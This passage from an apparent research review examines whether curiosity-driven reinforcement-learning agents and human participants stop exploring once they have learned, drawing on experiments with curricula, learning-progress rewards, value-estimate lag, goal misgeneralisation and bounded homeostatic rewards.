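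Colas and colleagues also added impossible goals, in which the arm had to push out-of-reach cubes that moved at random. With seven impossible goal types and four achievable ones, an agent that picks uniformly spends about 64% of its attempts on the impossible ones. The curriculum's advantage over uniform picking grew as the researchers added more impossible goals.

The agent returned to a skill it had mastered when its performance dropped. In the same run, success at placing cubes fell after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because the agent had been training on other things. The measured change in success rose, and the program began to choose placing more often. To test this in a controlled way, the researchers shifted another set of agents' perception of one cube after 237,500 episodes of training. Average success fell by about a quarter. Agents with the curriculum regained 95% of their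 earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that picked goals uniformly.

### A bonus that switches off

The *Minecraft* experiment compared a renewable exploration reward with one that ended when the agent had learned a skill. Kanitscheider and colleagues asked an agent to obtain particular items, from dirt to diamond tools. It had five minutes for each item and earned one point if it succeeded. Many items require others first. For example, an agent cannot mine iron until it has made a stone pickaxe. The table shows how many of the 107 items the agent learned to obtain at least 5% of the time.

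| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Target items picked uniformly, no bonus | 17 |
| Uniform picking, with a bonus for every item on the list | 43 |
| Uniform picking, with a bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| Learning-progress curriculum, with a bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

The bonus in the second row is a form of episodic novelty. The agent earned it for collecting any listed item, whatever its current target, and the bonus halved with each further copy of that item. The bonus helped the agent discover new items but also distracted it from difficult targets, because the agent could often earn more by gathering easy items it already knew how to get.

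The researchers then removed each item from the bonus once the agent could obtain it on request more than 10% of the time, and restored it if success fell below that level. This raised the total from 43 items to about 70. With no bonus for easy items, the agent went on to learn most of the iron items and most of those that need redstone, a mineral found deep underground. It did not become less acquisitive, and it still gathered the easy materials when it needed them for something else.

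The size of the improvement is less certain. Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although Kanitscheider and colleagues report little variation between runs. They also tuned the strength of the bonus for each method, and made it ten times as strong when they limited it to unlearned items. The stronger bonus worked partly because this limit stopped it from distracting the agent with easy items.

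The curriculum in the last row moves on from a goal well before the agent fully masters it. It gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, so an increase from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as an increase from 60% to 70%. In the four-goal example, the skill rising from 0.30 to 0.50 would count 2.5 times as much as the one falling from 0.80 to 0.60. The agent would still return to the skill it was losing, but would practice it less.

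When the curriculum counted only gains, the agent learned 79 items at its peak but repeatedly forgot many of them. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain how this cycle could start. The agent gets slightly better at collecting saplings, so the curriculum assigns that task more often. The agent then spends more time above ground and improves at other surface tasks, so the curriculum assigns more of those too. Meanwhile the agent forgets how to mine, and the curriculum does not adjust because it ignores losses. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the curriculum detects some progress underground and the agent relearns its old skills.

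The agent relearned quickly, which suggests that the network had kept much of the ability. During these cycles, the curriculum kept selecting tasks on which the agent was making progress, while the agent's range of skills grew and shrank. A system can therefore keep learning without gaining any new skills.

### Trivial goals

A list can also keep an agent busy with slight variations on what it already knows. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly arranges silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so the agent can make progress on each one, even though a person might regard them all as one skill.

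They tested a finite version of the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They listed 15 tasks they considered interesting and 90 dull variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on. They also added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. A learning-progress curriculum could filter out the impossible tasks but not the dull ones.

The researchers then asked GPT-3, a language model, which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. The program made any task GPT-3 labeled boring a thousand times less likely to come up. The table gives the median results of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

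| Method | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform picking | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress with the interest filter | 82 | 14 |

With the filtered curriculum, the agent learned more of the dull tasks as well as more of the interesting ones, probably because an agent that learns to gather materials for a difficult tool can also gather a few pieces of wood. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when the dull tasks were existing tasks under another name, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Rewording tasks can therefore, on its own, make more learning progress appear to be available.

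The interest filter makes exploration more efficient, but it doesn't set a point at which the agent has explored enough. By removing trivial goals, it moves the agent sooner to difficult ones, which may require more tools and territory. For a designer worried about agents acquiring these things, an agent that keeps pursuing trivial goals may be less of a concern.

### Predicting progress on goals the agent has not tried

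Testing an agent on every goal takes too long when there are many goals. The program could update its estimate of progress on a goal only when the agent practises that goal, but then it would miss any improvement that comes from practising other goals. Designers can group similar goals by hand, but skills may also carry over between groups.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) train a language model to estimate an agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal. The agent is also based on a language model and acts in a world described in text. The estimator learns from the agent's recent successes and failures, and the program keeps earlier versions of it. Progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current estimator's predicted chance of success and an earlier version's.

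Suppose an agent learns to water a rose, and the estimator also raises its prediction for watering a tulip. The tulip goal will show progress without being attempted, and may later drop out of the curriculum without being attempted either. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may get too little practice at a skill it lacks. Choosing some goals at random reduces this risk, and Gaven and colleagues choose at least 20% of goals this way throughout training.

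They compared the method with four others, which either tested the agent regularly or relied on its normal practice, and either treated each goal separately or used groups of goals defined by experts. Their method was the only one that let the agent master every goal in a large list that changed during training. It could estimate the agent's success on newly added goals from their similarity to older ones, so practice could shift to the new goals quickly.

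### Valuing a skill for what it makes possible

Learning progress on a goal does not measure what the skill might make possible later. Pappalardo and colleagues show that always picking the goal with the most expected progress is the best strategy if all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change what the agent can learn later. The last two conditions clearly fail in *Minecraft*, where having a pickaxe lets the agent get many other items.

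Their test used 256 goals in Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. Before training began, they asked the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash whether learning each goal would help with each of the others. They asked five times and used the share of positive answers as the strength of the link. The program then scored each goal as follows:

score = √|recent change in success| × (importance of the goal + its estimated later benefit)

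The later benefit is a sum over the goals that the skill might help with, directly or through one intermediate goal. It excludes any goal at which the agent already succeeds at least 90% of the time, so a skill loses this value once the agent has mastered all the goals it might help with. The program also made 10% of its picks from goals that the agent rarely achieved but seemed ready to learn, again using the language model's earlier judgements.

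One set of experiments measured success on a single target goal at a time. After about 1.5 billion steps, the full method averaged 44% success at reaching the Dungeon, compared with 2% for learning progress alone. It averaged 17% at holding 64 pieces of wood and 79% at placing a furnace, while learning progress alone averaged 0% on both. The full method learned to defeat a skeleton faster, but the two methods finished with about the same success rate. Agents that practised only the target had not succeeded at any of the four goals by the end.

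This comparison puts ordinary learning progress at a disadvantage, because the program has no way to choose among goals that have no importance of their own. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with half of the importance spread over the other goals. Learning progress alone still failed on the wood and the furnace. The researchers had tried six targets and kept the four on which at least one method succeeded, so the four are not a random sample.

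When all 256 goals mattered equally, the extra estimates sped up early learning slightly, but both methods ended with similar results. The estimates helped more when the agent could use a learned skill while pursuing another goal. Average success then reached 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and the agent achieved 41.3% of the goals at least once in testing, compared with 31.6%. Even the better agent never achieved about 150 of the goals, so it was far from overall satiation.

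In the most successful run on the wood target, the program concentrated on smaller amounts until the agent could collect them reliably, and then moved on to the full 64 pieces. The later-benefit term favors teaching the agent to gather resources that are useful only for reaching other goals.

### Fixed and growing lists

The Craftax list has goals for gathering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pieces of wood. An agent that masters all seven has no goal that requires more than 64 pieces. If the program added a goal of 128 when the agent mastered 64, then 256, and so on, each new goal would offer fresh progress and require twice as much wood, provided the world had enough trees and the agent had room to carry the wood. The selection rule would be the same in both cases, but only the fixed list would limit how much wood the agent's goals require.

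Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated kitchen on a growing list of tasks. GPT-4 regularly received the tasks the agent could do at least 60% of the time and those it could not yet do. It then suggested new tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. It was told that the aim was for the agent to learn "as many interestingly different tasks as possible". Over a million steps, agents given GPT-4's tasks learned more tasks than agents whose list grew by random additions, most of which were too hard.

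In this system, each task the agent masters gives GPT-4 another skill to build on when it suggests new tasks. The agent can therefore keep moving on to new tasks indefinitely, even if it never forgets anything, and the experiment ended only because the researchers had set a limit on training. Every task took place in the same kitchen, but a list-writing model with access to a larger world could propose goals beyond it. If developers stop adding tasks, the list becomes fixed again, and the agent stops acquiring new skills once it has learned all the tasks it can.

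## Experiments on people: do curious humans stop when they have learned?

People show signs of seeking both learning progress and novelty. They tend to leave an activity when they stop improving at it, and they are drawn to things they have rarely seen. Psychologists study this by letting volunteers choose among several activities, usually for a flat fee, and recording their choices. Many participants move on after mastering an activity, but others keep repeating what they can already do, and some keep working at activities that are impossible to learn.

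### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game. On each turn, the player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, and guessed which of two foods it liked. The game then showed whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in only one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. The next family also varied in a second feature, which had no effect on the food. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the game chose the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

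Players made 15 compulsory guesses for each family and then 250 free choices, all for a flat payment of $1. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal except to finish. The table shows how each group divided its free choices.

| Family | No goal | Told to expect a test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
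| One feature, plus an irrelevant one | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combined | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered if the player got 13 out of 15 guesses right. Of the 186 players without a goal, 52 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

Players without a goal who mastered only one or two families favoured the easiest one, so many of them stayed with an activity that had little left to teach them. The 52 who mastered all three learnable families preferred the two hardest of the four, including the random one. This is weak evidence against satiation, because the game made them use their remaining turns even after they had mastered everything learnable. The players who expected a test also had a reason to persist with the random family, since their instructions implied that they could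 learn all four.

### How much learning progress explains

To find out what guided these choices, the researchers gave each family a score:

score = a × recent success rate + b × learning progress

They fitted the weights a and b separately for each player and assumed that players were more likely to choose families with higher scores. They measured learning progress as the absolute change in the player's success rate over the last 15 guesses, which makes it a form of competence progress.

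The researchers compared models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Random choice scored 693. The model with both terms averaged 492, about 22 points lower than each player's best simpler model. It gave a typical choice a probability of about 38%, compared with about 36% for the best simpler model and 25% for random choice. It had the lowest AIC for 74% of the players without a goal and 71% of the others. Learning progress therefore modestly improved the predictions for most players.

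Not everyone sought progress, despite the better fit. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other group, and players varied widely. Many had negative weights, so they tended to avoid families on which their success rate was changing.

The measure is also affected by luck. It compares the success rate on the first 10 of the last 15 guesses with the rate on the last 9. On the random family, chance alone would make these rates differ by about 14 percentage points on average, while on a perfectly mastered family they would be equal. A player who followed this measure exactly would therefore still prefer the random family to a mastered one.

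Even so, players guided mainly by learning progress spent less time on the random family than players who mainly sought out families with low success rates. After about 80 turns, the players who sought low success rates increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. Of these players, 35% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of those guided by progress. However, improvement could partly be the cause of the apparent preference for progress. Someone who happens to practise the hardest learnable family will improve at it, and the model may then classify that practice as a preference for progress.

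Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, examined the choices of 159 players from the group without a goal. The players were the same, so this was not an independent replication. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four possible motives: success rate, uncertainty, and the recent change in each. Uncertainty was the variance of the player's recent results, which is highest when half the guesses are right.

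Models with three or four motives generally did better than simpler ones, and the combination that most often fitted best contained success rate and both kinds of change. In simulations, a single motive could reproduce the behaviour of the 30 weakest learners, who preferred the easiest family, but not that of the 30 best learners, who spent more time on harder families. The easiest family was also popular at the beginning and end of the session, so some players apparently returned to it long after they had anything left to learn from it.

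### Leaving an activity and choosing the next

Learning progress and novelty may affect different decisions. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) separated the decision to leave an activity from the choice of where to go next. Their 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three characters that disappeared behind a long hedge. Participants guessed where a character would come out, saw the answer, and then either continued with that character or switched. One character's position varied a lot around a fairly stable average. Another stayed close to its average, but the average often jumped. The third fell between the other two on both measures.

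The researchers used a statistical model of learning to estimate each player's prediction errors. They defined current progress as the previous error minus the present one, and expected progress as the present error minus the error the player could expect next time. Novelty fell with every turn the player spent on a character.

Players were more likely to leave when their progress was low. An increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of leaving by about 12%. Novelty had no significant effect on this decision, but it affected where players went next more than progress did. A character that was one standard deviation more novel than the alternative had 2.4 times the odds of being chosen, whereas the same advantage in expected progress multiplied the odds by 1.3. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on, and one standard deviation later in the game it multiplied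 the odds by about 1.5.

When these players stopped making progress on one character, they became more likely to try another. Someone who behaves this way can have enough of one skill and still have a reason to look for new ones. The experiment could not show what happens when a player has finished with everything, because the game ended once any character had hidden 35 times. It also included no character that was impossible to learn, though players did not get measurably better at predicting the noisiest one and tended to name it as their least favourite. Poli and colleagues excluded four people who never switched characters, so the results leave out the players least inclined to explore.

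In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 102 four-year-olds who played a touchscreen version of the game. The children favoured characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress, and those who were more interested in progress also learned better.

An earlier experiment gave less support to the idea that learning progress guides people's choices. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, let adults choose among games of graded difficulty without giving them a goal. Players moved gradually from easy games to hard ones, repeated games much more often than expected by chance, and tried the hardest games even when these were far beyond their skill. According to Poli and colleagues, players' reports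 of how much they had improved were unrelated to what they chose next. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of their own progress, so their own experiment estimated progress from participants' guesses instead.

It is also unclear which kind of progress people follow. The monster study used absolute changes, so a skill that a player was losing would become attractive again. The hide-and-seek study used signed changes, so getting worse would make a player more likely to leave. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for the absolute version from machine learning results in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, and say that new experiments are needed to distinguish between the interpretations.

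### A random region that kept its appeal

The strongest evidence that people keep exploring randomness comes from an experiment in which they searched for money. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a maze of 61 images. Each image had three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. A path of six images led to the goal, and wrong turns led to two trap images near the start. One disk below the path's fourth image led to a random region of 50 images. For each image in that region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 images at random.

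Participants had to find a goal five times. The researchers told them that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but arranged the maze so that each person would almost certainly find the same one every time. The 17 people whose goal was worth 4 francs could not earn more by searching further, while the 21 whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one.

The 2-franc group spent the most time in the random region, and its searches did not get significantly shorter over the last four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although they had already found the best prize. Most participants probably didn't stay there because they were unsure of the route. When asked to draw the maze afterwards, 30 of the 57 reconstructed the entire path from the traps to the last image before the goal, and at least 75% drew each link correctly.

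The researchers compared four models of this behaviour. Three used novelty, surprise or information gain as an intrinsic reward, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. Novelty was calculated with the same formula as a coverage reward, −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of visits that went to image s. Suppose a participant has spent 30% of their steps in the random region, spread evenly over its 50 images, and 10% on each image of the main path. Each image in the random region then has a novelty of about 5.1, compared with 2.3 for each image on the path. The region stays attractive to a novelty seeker because its visits are spread over so many images. Surprise also persists there, whereas information gain fades.

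Novelty predicted people's choices best, and information gain came second. Simulated novelty seekers also kept visiting the random region, as people did, and reproduced the differences between the groups. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices correctly, compared with 33% by chance.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the 4-franc group to people who keep scrolling through social media when they have other things to do. But the 4-franc group was small, and the analysis may understate how persistent its members were. The researchers assumed that people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions were not paying attention, and excluded four of them, three from the 4-franc group. The 2-franc group is a less clear case of curiosity, since the better prizes might have been in the random region.

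These results may be compatible with those from the monster and hide-and-seek games, which offered a handful of activities that soon became familiar, whereas the maze had dozens of images to discover and a prize to find. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) also found that novelty best explained people's exploration, in a similar maze without a random region. The paper noted that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if participants were asked to draw the most accurate map.

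### When everything has been learned

A potion-making game comes closer to showing what people do once they have mastered every available goal. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), 175 students chose which of six potions to make on each of 144 turns, then guessed its recipe. Many worked on one potion until they found its recipe before moving to the next. Some who learned all six then alternated among them, as if checking that they still remembered the recipes. Eight people mostly repeated a few potions they could already make. They succeeded on 67% of their own choices, but only 46% of a later test that covered every potion.

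Ordinary learning progress cannot explain why someone sticks with a potion through a series of failures, because the success rate stays at zero. Molinaro and colleagues therefore measured latent progress, based on how many possible recipes the player had ruled out. For a potion with 12 possible recipes, the share left to try drops from 1 to 0.25 after nine different failures. It drops to zero when the player finds the right recipe. A model that combined this share with success rate accounted for about 63% of participants, compared with 12% for one that combined ordinary learning progress with success rate.

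In the winning model, the success rate drove people away from potions they had mastered. The average weights were about −4.0 for success rate and −2.8 for the share of recipes left to try. A mastered potion scores about −4.0 and one with a quarter of its recipes left scores about −0.7, so the model predicts a strong preference for the nearly solved potion. Once the player has mastered all six potions, their scores are equal and the model predicts a random choice among them. This resembles the simulated agents that wandered after their information gain ran out. Like those agents, the students had to use all their turns, so the game could not show whether they would have preferred to stop.

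*Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) gave people more freedom to leave. In one experiment, 98 people guessed numbers produced by a series of machines, and after three guesses on a machine they could move on to a new one. Their pay was the same even if they did nothing. On average, they made about eight guesses per machine and stayed longest with machines whose numbers had a variance of 1. These machines were fairly easy to predict, and in a simulation of learning progress with a prior variance of 10, progress on them soon became small. People who expected less variation might have kept learning for longer, but participants may also have stayed because they enjoyed guessing correctly.

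In a second experiment, designed to separate success from difficulty, Brändle and colleagues had 44 people uncover numbers on a grid, with no goal and no payment for high numbers. Participants stayed longer on grids of intermediate difficulty, but also on grids with higher numbers. Enjoying success can therefore keep people at an activity after they have stopped learning from it.

### From people to artificial agents

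All these experiments were short. The monster game took up to an hour, and the hide-and-seek game lasted an average of 74 guesses. The experiments cannot show whether someone who leaves an activity would return the next day, or whether people would lose interest in a random region over a week. None of the games let players accumulate lasting territory or tools, so the results provide little evidence about acquisitive pressure.

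The models are fitted to people's choices, and different motives can produce the same choices. A player may leave a mastered activity because they have stopped making learning progress, or because they are tired or want variety. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that their novelty model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, may not reflect the mental process behind the choices. In 2022, Poli and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether learning progress activates the brain's reward circuits.

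An artificial agent trained on learning progress alone would lack most of people's other motives, unless its designer added them or it acquired them in training. Training on human writing does not guarantee human-like choices either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models chose their goals differently from people in a similar potion-making task.

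## Experiments on trained policies: what agents do once the reward has run out

A curious agent's reward, value estimate and policy can each satiate, though not necessarily at the same time. The reward satiates when new experience stops producing it. The value estimate satiates when the agent no longer predicts curiosity rewards. The policy satiates when the agent behaves differently, for example by standing still or turning to its assigned task. The mathematical limits on curiosity rewards apply only to the reward, but a safety argument depends on the policy changing.

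### Value estimates that lag behind the reward

Many agents correct a state's value slightly after each visit:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discounted value of next state − old value)

Suppose past curiosity rewards have given a room a value of 1, but the agent can learn nothing more there and the room leads to no other reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each revisit removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value falls to 0.35 after 10 revisits and 0.12 after 20. If the agent never goes back, a value stored in a table stays at 1. A neural network might still lower its estimate as it learns about similar rooms.

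The lag can be much longer if outdated values are updated from each other. For example, an agent that discounts the future by 1% per step might walk back and forth between two adjoining rooms, each with a value of 1. Each room's value is updated from the other's, so a revisit lowers it by only about a thousandth, and halving the values takes roughly 700 visits to each room. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes this kind of behaviour, in which the bonus for reaching new areas persists in the value estimate, so agents explore too much and may get stuck moving between neighbouring states.

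The policy can in turn lag behind the value estimate. In actor-critic methods, which are common, the critic estimates values and the actor is the policy. Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. When rewards run out, every action at first turns out worse than predicted. If all actions are equally unrewarding, the resulting corrections cancel on average, so they change the policy randomly without making the agent more likely to stop. Once the critic also predicts zero, the corrections disappear and the agent keeps behaving as it did at that point. Many training programs add a small bonus for varied actions, which then moves the policy towards random choices.

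### Keeping curiosity in a separate estimate

Morere and Ramos propose that agents learn two sets of values. One, Q, predicts only task rewards, and the other, U, predicts only exploration rewards. The agent chooses the action with the highest combined score:

score = Q + κ × U

Setting κ to zero switches curiosity off without any relearning, and raising it switches curiosity back on. The usual weighted sum of the two rewards keeps their effects mixed in a single set of values.

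They tested the difference in a small taxi game on a five-by-five grid. The agent earned 1 point for delivering a passenger and lost 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. The exploration reward was 0 the first time the agent tried an action in a given state and −1 each time it repeated it. Exploration ended when the agent scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row, which took an average of 111 episodes for agents with separate values and 242 for agents with combined values. Afterwards, the agents with separate values averaged 0.08 points per episode, while those with combined values averaged −33.26, equivalent to over 330 mistakes per episode. The penalties for repetition were presumably still steering these agents towards actions they had seldom tried.

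In a related test, Morere and Ramos simulated the end of exploration by also stopping all learning. This puts combined values at a disadvantage, because an agent that kept learning from the task reward alone would gradually correct the values of the states it revisited. But developers often stop learning when they deploy an agent, and combined values then keep whatever curiosity reward is still in them.

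Another approach changes the form of the bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even a bonus that shrinks with familiarity can change which policy is best for the task. A bonus avoids this if it equals the change in some score, called a potential, that the designer assigns to each state:

bonus = discount × potential of new state − potential of old state

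An agent that wanders in a circle gains nothing, since it ends with the potential it started with. The article lists several ways to convert curiosity rewards into a potential-based or related form, including one practical enough for *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another treats what the agent knows as part of its state. Signed learning progress then already comes close to the safe form, with lower prediction error as higher potential. However, the guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent may not learn.

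### Policies that cannot see what they have done

A policy that receives only the agent's position must give the same action probabilities at the door of a room on the first visit as on the thousandth, because its input is identical. It can't contain the rule "enter new rooms, and stop when there are none left". The agent may seem to lose interest during training, but only because the training program keeps changing the policy. Once training ends, the agent keeps using the policy from the last update.

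*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) explains why this also makes exploration harder to learn. It compares the problem to a task in which turning left gives a reward of 1 on odd steps and turning right gives a reward of 1 on even steps. A policy can get 1 every time if its input includes whether the step is odd or even, but can average only 0.5 without that information. Likewise, if a policy's input doesn't include its visit counts, a count bonus seems to change for no reason.

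The proposed remedy is to add the missing numbers to the policy's input, so that the reward depends only on information in that input. These numbers are the visit counts for all states for a count bonus, and the average and variance of the states visited so far for one version of the entropy reward.

Letting the policy see its counts generally helped agents cover more of several mazes and of a large 3D map with lava, water and jump pads. In a maze whose goal required 75 coordinated actions, three training methods came close to the best possible score only when the policy could see its counts. One of these methods gave the policy a memory, with which it could in principle have learned to count, but seeing the counts still helped.

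The results were less consistent in DeepSea, a standard test of hard exploration. The rival method trained one policy to explore and a separate one to do the task. On the largest version of DeepSea, the best agents with visible counts scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.10 for the best agents with separate policies. But this clear advantage appeared with only one of the three learning algorithms. With the other two, agents with visible counts often did no better than agents with separate policies.

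Showing a policy its visit counts lets it learn to stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will. One of the bonuses that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to a state and nothing after that. An agent that has visited every state would still need a small penalty for acting to make it stop. Learning progress is harder to handle because the reward depends on everything the agent's prediction network has learned, and a policy can hardly take in all of that network's weights. A designer could instead give the policy a summary, such as recent progress in each region, which curriculum programs already compute.

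### Curious agents in new levels of a game

An early study of curiosity in *Super Mario Bros.* tested both a frozen policy and one that kept learning after the reward had nearly run out. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the first level with only a prediction-error reward. They then ran its policy unchanged on the next two levels, and separately let it keep learning there from curiosity. The table shows the average distance each agent covered.

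| Level | Frozen policy | Policy that kept learning | New agent with the same training time on that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 466 | 400 |
| 3 | 319 | 98 | 12 |

On level 3, the frozen policy went more than three times as far as the policy that kept learning. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a certain point, and everything before it had become predictable. The agent received almost no curiosity reward, and continued training slowly ruined the policy. They compare this to boredom, but the agent lost a skill it had already acquired rather than keeping it and choosing not to use it.

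The frozen agent kept moving through a level it had never seen, without any reward. It did poorly on level 2, which is set at night. The policy had only seen daylight, so it may not have recognised its surroundings, and satiation probably had nothing to do with the result.

Some designers want exploration to outlast the reward. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), an agent learns an exploration policy from counts of the states it visits and the changes it causes. The researchers then freeze that policy and use it to guide learning in new environments. A safety measure that relied on the reward running out would have no effect on such an agent after training.

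### Learning when to stop exploring

A policy or reward with a memory can learn to explore first and then stop. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce the intrinsic reward. They simulated many lifetimes, each with a new, untrained agent that had hundreds of episodes in which to learn. The network computed rewards from the agent's entire history. Over successive lifetimes, they adjusted the network so that agents trained on its rewards would collect more reward from their tasks.

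In one test, a set of empty rooms contained an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of an agent's lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight there every time. Count bonuses and prediction-error rewards also encouraged exploration, but they hindered the agent after it had found the goal.

The learned reward ended exploration because every earlier lifetime had exactly one goal. In a world with a second, more valuable goal, the same reward could stop an agent exploring too soon. A learned reward could also restart exploration. When the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes, the reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap and made the agent less committed to the object it currently favoured.

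In this system, the memory that ends exploration is in the reward network, not in the agent's policy. A developer who copied only the policy would lose the signal to stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which gives the policy itself a memory spanning many episodes. RL² did better in the same environment because its policy could immediately use what it knew. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in the controls, the RL² policy did poorly, while the learned reward could still train new agents.

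*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trained a policy with memory on goals that the system set for itself. The policy isn't given its goal and must discover it by acting. It receives its past observations, actions and rewards from a series of episodes, so it can search in early episodes and repeat what worked in later ones. A second policy looks for goals that are hard for the first. The system then favours goals at which the first policy fails between 10% and 90% of the time after several episodes of practice.

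On unfamiliar tasks in grid worlds, the policy reached more than twice as many goals in 20 episodes as random actions did. Its average score rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, although its weights no longer changed. Hard tasks remained a problem, and in two of the three sets of tasks it scored nothing on 60% of them. These results show that a frozen policy can change from exploring to using what it has found. But the change depends on finding a goal, and the test did not measure what the policy would do in a world it had fully learned that contained no goal.

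Memory also complicates comparisons between rewards. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* explains that an episodic bonus depends on the agent's history, which a policy with memory can approximate. Two agents with the same bonus may therefore learn different habits if one remembers more than the other.

### Habits that outlast their purpose

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that earned a reward for each chest it opened, using up one key per chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

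The agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible. The agent collected keys more often than it opened chests, which may have made that rule easier to learn.

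Another of their experiments showed that a policy can keep going after the agent's own value estimate has peaked. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always next to the wall at the end of a level. The agent's critic came to assign the highest value to being at the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's value estimate fell as soon as the agent had passed the wall.

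An agent trained with a curiosity reward could learn a similar habit. In a training world without randomness, unfamiliar things are usually also things the agent can learn from. An agent rewarded for learning progress may therefore learn the simpler rule "go to whatever looks new", and it would then behave like an agent rewarded for novelty. Langosco and colleagues did not use curiosity rewards in their experiments, so this is still a prediction.

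More varied training reduced the problem: when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. The equivalent for a curious agent would be to include some rooms that look new but contain nothing to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a way to find such cases automatically. The method favours training levels with high regret, which is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. These are often the levels on which the wrong rule fails. In grid worlds, this was more reliable than choosing levels at random, though not perfect. It would not help an agent learn to stop exploring unless unnecessary exploration reduced its score, because without a penalty for acting, an agent that wandered forever in a mastered world would have zero regret.

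### Satisfied agents that did not do their task

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) directly tested what agents learn from a reward with a proven limit, using a homeostatic reward and two small grid-world tasks. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less if it took longer.

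The agent also had three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open. Each ranged from 0 to 1, started every episode at 0.5 and grew a little at each step. A view the agent had not yet seen in that episode lowered the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or changing the state of a door lowered the matching need by up to 1. The program squared the three needs and added them to get the total drive, which began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The intrinsic reward was the fall in this drive:

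reward at step t = drive before the step − drive after it

As with learning progress, the rewards add up to the first value minus the last, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer proved that this limit also holds when later rewards count for less, because discounting only adds more subtractions.

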